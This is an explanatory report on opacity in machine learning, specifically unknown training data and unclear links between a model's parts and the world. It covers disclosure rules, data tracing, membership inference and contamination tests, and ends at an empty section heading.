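# Opacity from unknown training data and from unclear links between a model's parts and the world

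## The two kinds of opacity and how they differ

A model is opaque to someone who doesn't know enough about it to judge or explain its results. Philosophers of science developed the idea for computer simulations, but most writing on it now concerns machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) includes, among the sources of opacity, two that would remain even if every calculation were easy to follow. Input opacity is not fully knowing what data went into a model. Link opacity is not understanding how the model's parts relate to the features of the world that it tracks.

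Suppose a hospital buys a program that sorts chest scans into those with a tumour and those without. The vendor reports high accuracy but does not release the training images, so a radiologist cannot find out whether they included patients as old as hers or came from the kind of scanner she has. An engineer opens the program and finds several million numbers. One internal unit responds strongly to some scans and hardly at all to others, and nobody can say whether it is detecting a blood vessel, the edge of a rib, or something that has no name. The radiologist faces input opacity and the engineer faces link opacity. The vendor could help the radiologist a lot by releasing the images, but it could do much less for the engineer because it does not know what the unit responds to either.

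### What the engineer is looking at

The program is a neural network, a mathematical function built out of many small ones. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the standard description. Each small function, or neuron, takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the neurons before it, multiplies each by a factor called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple curve σ:

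a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The neuron's output, a, is its activation for that scan. Activations change from scan to scan, while the weights stay fixed after training. The first neurons receive the brightness of the pixels, and the last one outputs the model's decision.

The weights come from training. Engineers show the network scans with the right answer attached (the training data), measure how wrong its verdicts are with a loss function L, and nudge every weight in the direction that makes the loss smaller:

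new wᵢ = old wᵢ − ε · ∂L/∂wᵢ

Here ε is a small number that sets the step size. After many steps, the engineers test the network on scans they kept out of training, called the test set, and if it does well, they usually put it to use.

Both kinds of opacity come from this procedure. A training scan affects the weights only through these nudges, and the weights include no record of which scans changed them. Each weight ends up with whatever value reduced the loss, and nobody assigns it a meaning.

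### Opaque to whom, and how much

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who in 2009 called a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process" at that time. He added a stronger notion, essential opacity, for cases in which X's own nature makes such knowledge impossible, as when a computation has more steps than a human could check in a lifetime. The radiologist's ignorance of the training images is ordinary opacity. The scan program was never opaque to the vendor in the same way, and she could overcome this opacity if she were given the images.

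San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that the definition allows opacity to come in degrees, even though it seems to make opacity a yes-or-no matter, since one missing element is enough. An agent can learn more about a process over time without learning everything, and it would be odd to say that the process is still exactly as opaque to her. Two people can also know different amounts about the same process, and one person can know more about one process than about another. On this view, essential opacity sets the minimum level of opacity a process can have for a given agent, and the actual level can be well above it.

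San Pedro's example is a pendulum of length L swinging through an angle θ. Its equation of motion is

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For wide swings a physicist solves this numerically, on a computer, in more steps than anyone will follow. For small swings sin θ is very nearly θ, and the solution becomes θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t), which a student can check on paper. A bit of expert knowledge has brought the opacity down, in this case to nothing. San Pedro also considers the reply that the expert knowledge may only have absorbed the opacity, so that it now sits in the approximation instead of the computer. That reply seems to me­rit more worry with data than with pendulums. A vendor who sends the hospital a two-page summary of its training images has lowered the radiologist's opacity only as far as she has reason to trust whoever wrote the summary.

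Treating opacity as a matter of degree allows for data that are "partly known". A hospital that learns how many scans the vendor used, and from which countries, is better off than one that learns nothing. The idea of degrees does not provide a scale, though, and San Pedro leaves open whether anyone could measure them. The share of images that someone has seen would be a poor measure, because Humphreys's definition concerns the relevant elements. A list of 99 out of 100 source hospitals may omit the one that supplied nearly all the scans with tumours. What counts as relevant also depends on who is asking, and Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that there is often no common standard to settle it.

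### Unknown training data

Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, make Humphreys's "relevant elements" more specific. They divide an algorithm into an input, a procedure and an output, and define it as opaque to an agent who lacks justification for at least one of these. Their example is a face-recognition network. A user may not know which images the designers trained it on, which is input opacity. She may not know what happens in the layers between the first and the last, for instance because she does not know what a convolution is. Or she may be unable to accept the output, because the network classifies two photographs as showing different people when she knows they show the same person. Kubyshkina and Petrolo stress that input opacity concerns how the photograph the user feeds in relates to the training images, rather than the photograph alone. Input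 opacity also depends on choices by the designers that the user may have no way of seeing.

They also put the definition into logic. Write Kφ₁ for "the agent knows the input", □φ₂ for "she has evidence for the procedure" and Bφ₃ for "she believes the output". An algorithm is then opaque to her exactly when

¬Kφ₁ ∨ ¬□φ₂ ∨ ¬Bφ₃

so that one failure is enough. To show that the input can fail alone, they build a small model with four situations that the agent considers possible. The output holds in all four. The procedure holds throughout one of her bodies of evidence, which is all that □ requires. But the data are present in only three of the four, and K requires all of them. She has good grounds for the procedure and the result, and the algorithm is still opaque to her because she cannot rule out the fourth situation. One consequence of their reading of K is easy to miss: to know the data is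 to be aware of what they are, and the data may be wrong all the same. A hospital could know its training set down to the last image and have a bad training set.

How do people come to lack this knowledge? Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, describe four circumstances:

- The developer withholds all or part of the training sample, for commercial or ethical reasons. With medical images, patients' privacy is an obvious one.
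- The sample is so large, and so mixed in its formats, that people cannot check whether the data in it are reliable.
- The system learns in an open environment, such as the web or the roads that a self-driving car uses, and afterwards it is practically impossible to work out which data influenced it.
- The developer has converted the raw data into a form that means nothing to a human reader, usually by steps that nobody can reverse.

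Frequent retraining is a problem as well as size. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that when developers retrain a model every few weeks or months, a new version may replace the old one before reviewers have finished with it.

Calls for openness are mostly aimed at developers who withhold information about their training data, and disclosure solves that problem. Disclosure helps much less when the data came from the open web or survive only in converted form, because the developer may then know little more than the customer. If a vendor had gathered scans from all over the internet and kept only the numbers it converted them into, it could publish everything it has and the radiologist would still not know whose lungs were scanned.

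Training data are also distinct from the data of a single run, though writers on opacity do not always distinguish them. Creel describes three forms of transparency in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular input data. Creel holds that a person can have any of the three without the others. Her example of hardware affecting a run is balloon-borne telescopes, in which cosmic rays flip bits and corrupt the data in a way that reading the code would not reveal.

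Creel's example of opacity about data is the risk score that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Such scores often draw on the number of past arrests, and where the chance of arrest for the same offence differs by race, using that number brings the skew into sentencing. Detecting the skew requires knowing how the data came about, because neither the algorithm nor the code reveals it. With a trained model, one needs to know this about both the training data and the current input. A radiologist knows everything about the scan she enters, since she took it herself, but nothing about the scans used to train the model. The vendor may know about the training scans but not about hers. Creel's scheme doesn't fully cover the radiologist's problem, because Creel deliberately leaves out opacity that comes from companies or governments concealing information.

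Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero changed what they meant by "input" between papers. Their first paper counted the training set as input. A year later, in *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity* (2023), they made the training set part of the procedure and used "input" only for the test set, the new items that a classifier has to label. In this later sense, someone can lack justification for the input because she does not realise that a dog-recogniser uses the shape of the head, which is different from not knowing the training images. This report keeps the earlier meaning in "input opacity" because it is more convenient here.

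### Unclear links

Knowing all the training data would still leave a good deal unexplained. Stein and Raidl point out that researchers who have the training data, the learning algorithm, its settings and the source code have a complete representation of how the network learns, yet still cannot predict how training will go. In one set of experiments they cite, engineers changed only the parameters of the random distribution used to set the starting weights, and the error on the test set differed by up to 12 per cent. Researchers also cannot tell from the data and code which real-world patterns the trained network encodes.

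Facchini and Termine think that earlier taxonomies, including Creel's, focus too much on how a system works and too little on what a user can learn from it about the world. They coin the term "link opacity" for cases where scientists use a system to model a phenomenon but get too little information about what matters for explaining, predicting or controlling it, such as its causes, its mechanism or the laws that govern it. Their example is a molecular biologist who wants to know how certain mutations lead to a disease. She learns nothing about the mechanism from a deep neural network that predicts the disease from the genome. She learns no more about it from a decision tree, which is a readable list of yes-or-no questions about mutations, because she can follow every branch and still not know why those mutations make people ill.

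Facchini and Termine distinguish link opacity from semantic opacity, in which the format of a model's information prevents people from giving it a meaning. Each symbol in a rule-based system stands for something its author had in mind, but the weights in a neural network have only what Facchini and Termine call an instrumental meaning, as the values that make the error small. In their view, neither form of opacity is necessary or sufficient for the other, although semantic opacity can cause link opacity when the parts nobody can interpret are the ones that bear on the phenomenon.

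Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, cut the matter differently. They list eight sources of opacity in three groups:

| Group | Sources |
|---|---|
| Architectural | complexity; foreign representation |
| Analytical | missing skills and background knowledge; missing tools; lacking resources |
| Socio-technical | epistemic dependence on colleagues; lost knowledge; intentional concealment |

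"Foreign representation" covers two situations. A network may have learned a pattern that matches a human concept, such as "tree", but spread it over many neurons, so only the format is strange. Or it may respond to subtle patterns that mean nothing to people, so the content is strange too. Link opacity is not in the table. Mann and colleagues discuss it, using the example of uncertainty about which parts of a model represent which parts of the world, but they do not count it as a separate source because they think it results from complexity and foreign representation together.

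Whether link opacity is a separate kind of opacity affects where a laboratory should spend its time. If it is only a by-product of complexity and foreign representation, then a small model in familiar terms should be free of it, and the remedy for a large one is better tools for looking inside. The biologist's decision tree counts against that view, because it is small and uses her own terms, yet she still faces link opacity. Mann and colleagues partly concede the point when they recommend learning more about the target phenomenon as well as working on the model, since the first remedy would make little sense if the problem lay wholly in the architecture. In their favour, no biologist will get far with a network of a hundred million weights until somebody has worked out what at least some of its components respond to.

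Two different problems seem to have ended up under one name. The first, called "link opacity" here, is not knowing which components correspond to which features, and it is the engineer's problem with the scan program. The second is a lack of evidence that the model, however readable, is connected to the phenomenon in the way a scientist needs. The philosopher Emily Sullivan's term for this, "link uncertainty", better fits the biologist's case. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) illustrates the difference with a model that judges whether a coloured picture shows an even or an odd number, using two internal units known to represent "number" and "colour". A user can see how each unit affects the verdict, but not whether colour has anything to do with being even. She already knows that it doesn't, but she would lack that kind of knowledge about a new disease.

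Wetzel and colleagues warn that even after someone links a model's parts to the world, by finding out which features the model tracks and what each unit contributes, the features themselves may look arbitrary, like an electoral district drawn to suit a party.

### Each without the other

Greif observes that opacity about a model's inner workings and opacity about what it represents often occur together but need not. The same is true of opacity from unknown training data and opacity from unclear links between a model's parts and the world.

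For a clear link with unknown data, take a case from physics. The Ising model is a grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. When the grid is cold most of them line up, and when it is hot they point at random. Wetzel and colleagues report on a network with only two neurons between its input and its output that learned to recognise the change from one state to the other. By inspecting those two neurons, the physicists who built it verified that it had learned the magnetisation, the average direction of the magnets:

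m = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)/N, with each sᵢ equal to +1 or −1

Suppose the physicists had lost their training files. A colleague with only the weights could still repeat the inspection and see the link between the network's parts and the world as clearly as before. But she would not know which temperatures or grid sizes the network was trained on, so she could not tell where it stops being reliable.

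AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, is an example of the reverse. Its developers trained it largely on structures from a public archive. These data are about as open as training data get, even if no one person has checked them all. Yet in January 2020 a staff member of Foldit, an online game about folding proteins, said it was very hard to take such a network apart and see what concepts it was learning. AlphaFold had made structures easier to predict without directly adding to anyone's understanding of how sequence and structure are related. Boge, a philosopher of science, quoted the remark at the start of a paper on this gap between scientific success and human understanding. Researchers have since made progress in reading protein models, but the example still shows that public training data do not by themselves reveal what a model's components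 stand for.

The two problems are independent, but solving one can make the other easier to solve. An engineer who has the training scans can pull out the fifty that most strongly activate a unit she doesn't understand. If all fifty come from one hospital and carry its mark in the corner, she has probably found a shortcut, a property that predicts the right answer in those data and nowhere else. Without the scans, she has to guess what to test the unit on. Conversely, a unit that clearly responds to a hospital's mark is a clue to what was in the training set.

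This is a reason to begin with the data. Someone with a trained model first has to establish what it learned from, using the developer's documents or, if there are none, the model itself. She can then ask what those data could have taught it, including shortcuts. Matching components to features is worthwhile only after that, and each match is a guess until she has intervened on the component and seen what changes. Even if a component does track a feature, she needs evidence from outside the model to connect that component to the phenomenon she wants to explain. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* discusses philosophers' disagreement about whether a model that nobody understands can provide understanding of anything else. The radiologist may have to decide whether to rely on the scan program before any of this work is finished.

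## Establishing what data a model was trained on

A radiologist who wants to know what data a scan-analysis program was trained on would start with the vendor's documents, because she can read them in an afternoon. If the vendor has published the training data, she can also search it for scans like her own. If she has neither the documents nor the data, she has to test the model for signs that it was trained on particular scans.

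### Datasheets, model cards and open data

The most useful document for her would be a datasheet. Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 that whoever builds a dataset should answer a standard list of questions about why they collected it, what one item consists of, how they chose and labelled the items, what they threw away, and which uses they would advise against. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller 2025) mentions datasheets as a way to make bias in the data easier to spot. A datasheet for chest scans would list the hospitals, the makes of scanner, the patients' ages and the share of scans with a tumour. It would also record whether each diagnosis rested on a biopsy or only on another radiologist's opinion.

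She is more likely to get a model card, which is a page or two on the finished model's intended use and test results, perhaps with a short passage on its data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a survey of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in which only 44.2 per cent of models had a card. Those cards had little structure in common.

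Documents like these remedy only what Müller calls shallow opacity, where a party in power could give the answer but chooses not to. Outsiders also cannot check the documents without the data.

Publishing the data would solve that, but few developers do it. Many models are called "open" only because anyone can download their weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the data recipe that the usual definition of open source requires. However, a public consortium in Switzerland released the weights, data and training code of its national model, and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle does the same for its OLMo language models. A scientist who is free to choose her model has a good reason to pick one of these. She should still check that the published files are the ones the developers used, since developers usually filter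 and mix their data before training and may repeat some of it.

### What developers disclose

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness about their flagship models. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The team had replaced or changed most of the indicators since 2024 and made several stricter, so part of the fall is due to a harder test. Companies also cooperated less. Of those the team contacted, 30 per cent agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

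Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data. Five indicators cover the amount of data, its languages, its subject areas, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether the description is good enough for someone to rebuild it. The average score on these indicators was 15 per cent, and eight of the 13 companies scored zero. IBM met all five, and without it the average would be about 8 per cent. Companies scored higher, at 31 per cent, on disclosing how they had obtained their data, although only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed.

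Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits give companies a reason not to disclose their training data. IBM's full marks show that a company can still disclose a great deal.

A high score on the index would still leave a scientist unsure what data a model was trained on, because several indicators cover only a company's five largest sources of data by volume. A small collection of records on a rare disease might shape everything a model produces about that disease, yet be far too small to count among those five.

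Regulators review medical devices, but the public still learns little about the data behind them. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a summary for each device it clears. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) checked 1,012 of these summaries for 17 kinds of information and found an average of 3.3 per summary. Fewer than one in ten gave the source of the training data. Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed 692 devices in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024). Only 3.6 per cent of the approvals reported race or ethnicity, and 81.6 per cent did not give the ages of the people studied. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Fehr and colleagues scored the public documentation of 14 radiology products certified in Europe. The scores ranged from 6.4 to 60.9 per cent, with a median of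 29.1, and information about training data was among the main gaps.

These figures cover only what is public, and a vendor may have told the regulator far more. The patients described in such summaries are also often the ones in the test set. If the program did well on test patients like the radiologist's own, that is evidence in its favour whatever data it was trained on, but it doesn't help her guess where else the program might fail.

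### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Nobody could enforce it for the first year. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

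Providers have to fill in a template with three sections. The first identifies the provider and the model and gives the broad types of data. The second lists the sources, separated into public datasets, private datasets, web scraping, users' data and synthetic data (data that another model produced). For scraped data, large companies have to name the top 10% of web domains by volume. The third section covers how the provider handled copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

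Blankvoort and colleagues searched for published training data summaries in January 2026 and found five. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), they report that the summary for Microsoft's Phi failed and the other four passed, with the Swiss model Apertus getting top marks. By March, OpenAI, Google and xAI had published nothing that followed the template. The AI Office made its first formal requests for information in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies received requests because they had neither published a detailed summary nor joined the Office's informal talks.

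This summary is meant mostly for people with rights to enforce, such as authors and publishers, and under the Act it should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. A chemist could use one to find out whether a developer had scraped a certain journal's website, but not whether a particular article was in the data or how many times the model had processed it. The radiologist would get no summary, because a program that only sorts chest scans is not a general-purpose model. The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, which would normally cover medical devices, but the EU has postponed those rules until 2 August 2028.

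California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners of the data, a rough number of data points, the period in which the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The collection period is probably the most useful item for a scientist. If a model's data really do stop in 2023, an experiment first reported in 2024 is a fair test of it. The law does not require a breakdown by patient group or field of research, and it covers only systems that generate content, so it does not apply to the scan program either.

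### Tracing an output back to open data

When a training corpus is open, a scientist can work backwards from a single output to matching text in the corpus. In 2025 the Allen Institute released OLMoTrace, which finds passages in an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in its training text. That text contains more than four trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The search takes seconds because the institute has built an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. This puts all the occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a computer can find them by repeatedly halving the range where they could be, much as people look up a word in a dictionary. Searching four trillion positions takes only about 42 halvings.

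From each point in the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of tokens that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and it discards runs that lie inside longer ones. It then keeps those that are least likely to be commonplace, which it judges by multiplying together the frequencies of their tokens:

P(run) = p(t₁) · p(t₂) · … · p(tₙ)

Runs that are long or contain rare words get low values. Finally, the tool shows documents that contain the surviving runs, starting with those most similar to the whole answer.

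Suppose a language model gives a chemist a melting point, and the tool finds the same sentence in the model's training data, on a student forum. She now knows that the claim was in the training data and that one of its sources is poor, but not whether the forum page caused the answer. The tool's makers warn against interpreting a match that way. If five hundred other pages contain the same sentence, deleting the forum page would change nothing. A document can also influence the answer without matching it, as when a textbook gives the same information in different words.

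Whether deleting a document would change the output is the question that influence estimation tries to answer. Let θ be the weights after normal training and θ₋z the weights after training without the item z. The influence of z on the model's loss for some case x is

Δ(z, x) = L(x; θ₋z) − L(x; θ)

A positive value means that the model does worse on x without z. Nobody can afford to retrain a large model once for every item, so researchers estimate the difference. The classic estimate is the influence function, an old statistical tool that Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017. For a model with n training items it is

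Δ(z, x) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(x; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ)

The two gradients, marked ∇, show how the loss on each item would change if the weights moved slightly. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the weights.

This can work well, for example in a model with a single weight θ, which is its prediction of tumour size. Suppose the model is trained on 100 tumours that average 20 mm, one of which measures 70 mm. With the loss ½(size − θ)², H equals 1 and the large tumour's gradient is 20 − 70 = −50. The formula predicts that removing this tumour would change θ by −50/100, or −0.5 mm. Recomputing the average without it gives a change of −50/99, or about −0.505 mm.

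Influence is much harder to estimate in deep networks. H has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it, and the derivation assumes that training has settled at a single lowest point of the loss, which is rarely true. The estimates can still be informative. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2024) compared a gradient-based method of this family with keyword search, using a model with eight billion weights and a corpus of more than 160 billion tokens. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a given fact, while the gradient method was better at finding passages that changed the model's prediction. The team tested this change by training the model for one extra step on a passage and checking whether the right answer became more probable. The two kinds of passage overlapped more as models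 grew but still differed. A chemist looking for possible sources of a claim should therefore use text search, but she needs an estimate of influence to find which data to remove so that the model stops making the claim.

### Testing whether an item was in the training set

When the developer withholds the training data, outsiders have only the model to examine. They can use a membership inference test to try to determine whether a particular item was in the training set. Items in the training set are called members. Most of the literature calls these tests attacks, because researchers developed them to measure how much someone could learn about private records from a model.

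The simplest version relies on training having pushed the loss down on members. The tester picks a threshold τ and declares x a member if

L(f, x) < τ

Some items are easy, so a low loss does not prove that the vendor trained on them. A scan with a huge, obvious tumour will have a low loss either way.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each item with itself. The tester trains a set of reference models, half of them with x in their data and half without, and records the loss on x in each. This gives two distributions, p_IN and p_OUT, which the tester treats as bell curves. The score is the likelihood ratio

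Λ(x) = p_IN(L(f, x)) / p_OUT(L(f, x))

Suppose the loss on one scan averages 0.2 in models that trained on it and 0.5 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the vendor's model has a loss of 0.3 on that scan, the ratio is e^(−0.5)/e^(−2), which means that loss is about 4.5 times more likely if the model trained on the scan than if it did not. For the scan with the obvious tumour, the two curves would almost coincide, and the ratio would stay near 1.

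Carlini and colleagues also changed how researchers judge these tests. A test can have good average accuracy without identifying any single member with confidence. They argued for fixing the false-positive rate, the share of non-members wrongly flagged, at 0.1 per cent or less, and then counting how many members the test catches. Most earlier tests did badly by this standard, and their own test was ten times as powerful.

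Training reference models takes so much compute that for years nobody knew whether the poor results on large language models came from weak tests or from the models themselves. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models, with between 10 million and about 1 billion weights, on a large collection of web text. They ran the likelihood-ratio test with 128 reference models at a time and measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing.

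For models trained in the usual way, with one pass through an amount of data suited to the model's size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights. The largest model scored 0.553, hardly better than guessing. Doubling the reference models from 128 to 256 improved the result by only 0.2 per cent, so more computing would not have helped much. Many individual verdicts could also flip if the team retrained the model with the data in a different order.

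The test worked better when a model had trained on the same data more than once. When the team trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. In another run, ten passes through the data raised it from 0.573 to 0.797. This may help anyone testing a medical model, since developers with a few thousand scans normally go through them many times. But relying on this would be risky, because a smaller dataset did not always make the test more successful in these experiments.

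### From a flag to a probability

Suppose the radiologist's test catches 5 per cent of the scans that were in the training set, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. When the test flags a scan, the chance that the scan was in the training set also depends on the share of all candidate scans that were in it, which the test cannot supply.

Say she has 100,000 candidates and 1 per cent of them, 1,000 scans, were in the training set. The test flags 50 of those. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the other 99,000, which is 99 scans. Of the 149 flagged scans, 50 are members, or about 34 per cent. In general, with starting share π, true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f,

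P(member | flagged) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The answer changes a great deal with the starting share:

| Share of candidates in the training set | Chance that a flagged item was in it |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 98% |

Researchers usually evaluate membership tests on pools in which half the items were in the training data, which makes a positive result look more reliable than it would be if members were rare. When an auditor tests scans from a hospital that probably had no dealings with the vendor, few if any of the scans are likely to be members, so a positive result is more likely to be false.

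She learns almost nothing when the test does not flag a scan. Of the 99,851 unflagged scans, 950 are members, so the chance that any one of them is a member has fallen from 1 per cent to 0.95 per cent.

These numbers also assume a strong test, one that is 50 times as likely to flag a member as a non-member. Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 items that their test flagged most strongly in one model, from a pool that was half members. They found 713 members and 287 non-members, so members were about 2.5 times as likely to be flagged. With that ratio and a starting share of 1 per cent, a flagged item would have only about a 2.4 per cent chance of being a member.

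*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) presents a method that tries to limit the share of flags that are wrong, which was 66 per cent in the radiologist's example. The method scores how well each item fits the pattern of known non-members, then adjusts the scores before deciding which items to flag. However, it needs known non-members that are a fair comparison for the item being tested.

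### Whether such a test can prove membership

The calculation assumed a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the 34 per cent would fall to about 5 per cent. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can know this rate for a commercial model well enough to convince a third party such as a judge.

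Their reasoning starts from what the rate means. It is the probability that the test would flag x if the developer had trained the same model without x:

FPR = P(test flags x | f trained without x)

To measure how often a test wrongly concludes that a model was trained on an item x, one would have to train the model many times on everything except x. Outsiders don't have the rest of the data, and retraining a large model would cost too much anyway. Researchers have tried using other items as stand-ins for x, but Zhang and colleagues find fault with each way of choosing them.

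A common choice of text known to be outside the training set is material that appeared after the developer stopped collecting data. But newer articles mention newer events, so the model may have a higher loss on them for reasons unrelated to membership in the training set. Hayes and colleagues raise this problem with several published tests that reported AUCs of around 0.8 on language models.

One team narrowed the time gap by comparing papers posted in the month before a model's cutoff date with papers from the month after. Simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. This approach removes most of the bias, but it limits the test to papers from the month before the cutoff. If the developer last collected papers from the archive a year before the official cutoff, none of those papers were in the training set.

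An author might also compare a model's loss on her published text with its loss on unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random and could just as well have called him Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every line of the books from its training data. The model will still have a lower loss on the text with "Harry Potter" than on the same text with "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of reviews, encyclopaedia entries and fan fiction that exist because the books were published. The same would be true of a famous medical case that appears in hundreds of lecture notes.

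Rezaei and Liu (2022) had already found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that these tests often flagged non-members that closely resembled a member. An accused company could demonstrate this in court to discredit the auditor.

The likelihood-ratio test can estimate the false-positive rate that Zhang and colleagues say is missing, because half its reference models are trained without x. This works in a laboratory, where the experimenters choose the data and the training recipe. A hospital could probably afford to train a few hundred small scan classifiers, but it would have to guess what other scans the vendor used, and the false-positive rate it measured would be correct only for the scans it guessed.

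A better answer is to have the data's owner prepare in advance, and Zhang and colleagues recommend this themselves. Before publishing, the owner draws a code at random from a set 𝒳 of possible codes and hides it in the text. Such a code is known as a canary. Later, she ranks all the possible codes by the model's loss and claims membership only if hers is among the k lowest. If the model never trained on her text, nothing could have made it favour her code over the others, so

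FPR ≤ k / |𝒳|

With 1,000 possible codes and k = 10, the rate is at most 1 per cent, and she can prove this without knowing anything about the developer's data. The code has to be meaningless so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. A watermark, a slight and secret bias in word choice throughout a text, works on the same principle. According to Zhang and colleagues, it can be detected even when only 5 per cent of the training text carries it.

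For data already in circulation, they accept only one kind of evidence: the model reproduces a long and unusual passage from a short prompt, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. However, failing to extract a passage is little evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Hayes and colleagues could not in practice extract any of the 713 training examples they had correctly identified. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

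The radiologist is poorly placed to meet this standard. The vendor has already trained the program, nobody planted canaries in the scans, and a classifier has no text to reproduce. But she does not have to persuade a judge. She mainly wants to know whether the training set included patients like hers, so the weakness that Rezaei and Liu found matters less. In their view, the tests can pick out groups of similar items that a model has memorised, but not which item in the group was in the training set. If her test flags far more scans from one make of scanner than from another, she should treat that only as a reason to ask the vendor, because the difference could also arise from one scanner producing clearer images.

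### Test questions in the training data

Scientists often worry more narrowly that a model's training data included the benchmark used to measure its ability. This is a form of leakage, and it means a high score could come partly from memory. Developers could settle this by publishing how much their training data overlap with their tests, but none of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored did so adequately.

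Anyone can search an open training corpus for test questions. In 2020, OpenAI searched its own training data for GPT-3 by looking for runs of 13 words that also appeared in the test questions. This kind of search misses paraphrased or translated questions. It also wrongly flags a question that quotes a well-known passage when the corpus contains the passage but not the question.

For closed models, Oren and colleagues found a test with a false-positive rate that can be trusted, which they describe in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models* (2023). Many benchmarks are files whose questions stand in an arbitrary order. A model that has never processed the file has no reason to find that order more probable than any other. The tester therefore computes the probability that the model assigns to the whole file as published, shuffles the questions m times, and counts the number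 b of shuffled versions that score at least as high. The chance of a result this extreme without contamination is at most

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

If a model assigns a higher probability to a test set's published order than to any of 99 random shuffles, the p-value is 0.01. The published order therefore works as a canary string that doesn't have to be planted in the data. Oren and colleagues used a refined version of this comparison to detect contamination in a model with 1.4 billion weights. The test sets had 1,000 questions each and appeared in the training data only a few times.

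The method works only if the benchmark's questions were published in an arbitrary order, which rules out a file sorted by difficulty. The tester also needs the model's probabilities, which some companies do not provide. Finally, the developer must have trained on the questions in their published order, so the method will miss a benchmark whose questions were scattered individually through the training data.

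None of this carries over easily to medical images, which usually have no meaningful order to test. But a hospital can assemble its own test set from scans it took after the vendor froze the program. Those scans can't have been in the training data, whatever the vendor has disclosed.

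## Checking what the data could have taught the model

When a hospital tests the program on its newest scans, the program can't score well by memorizing them, but it can still score well by using a shortcut. If the vendor trained it on older scans from the same hospital, the new ones probably have the same mark in the corner and come from the same mix of patients. A program that learned to rely on the mark will do as well on them as it did on the older ones.

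A full list of sources doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because a mark that usually accompanies disease can lower the loss just as a tumour can. The radiologist therefore needs to know which regularities in the data would let a model score well without tracking the feature she cares about. She or the vendor can make four checks:

1. Look for duplicates and related items across the training and test sets.
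2. List what else varies with the label, which is the right answer attached to each item.
3. Train a model on inputs with the relevant part removed.
4. Test on data from a new source.

### The two hospitals

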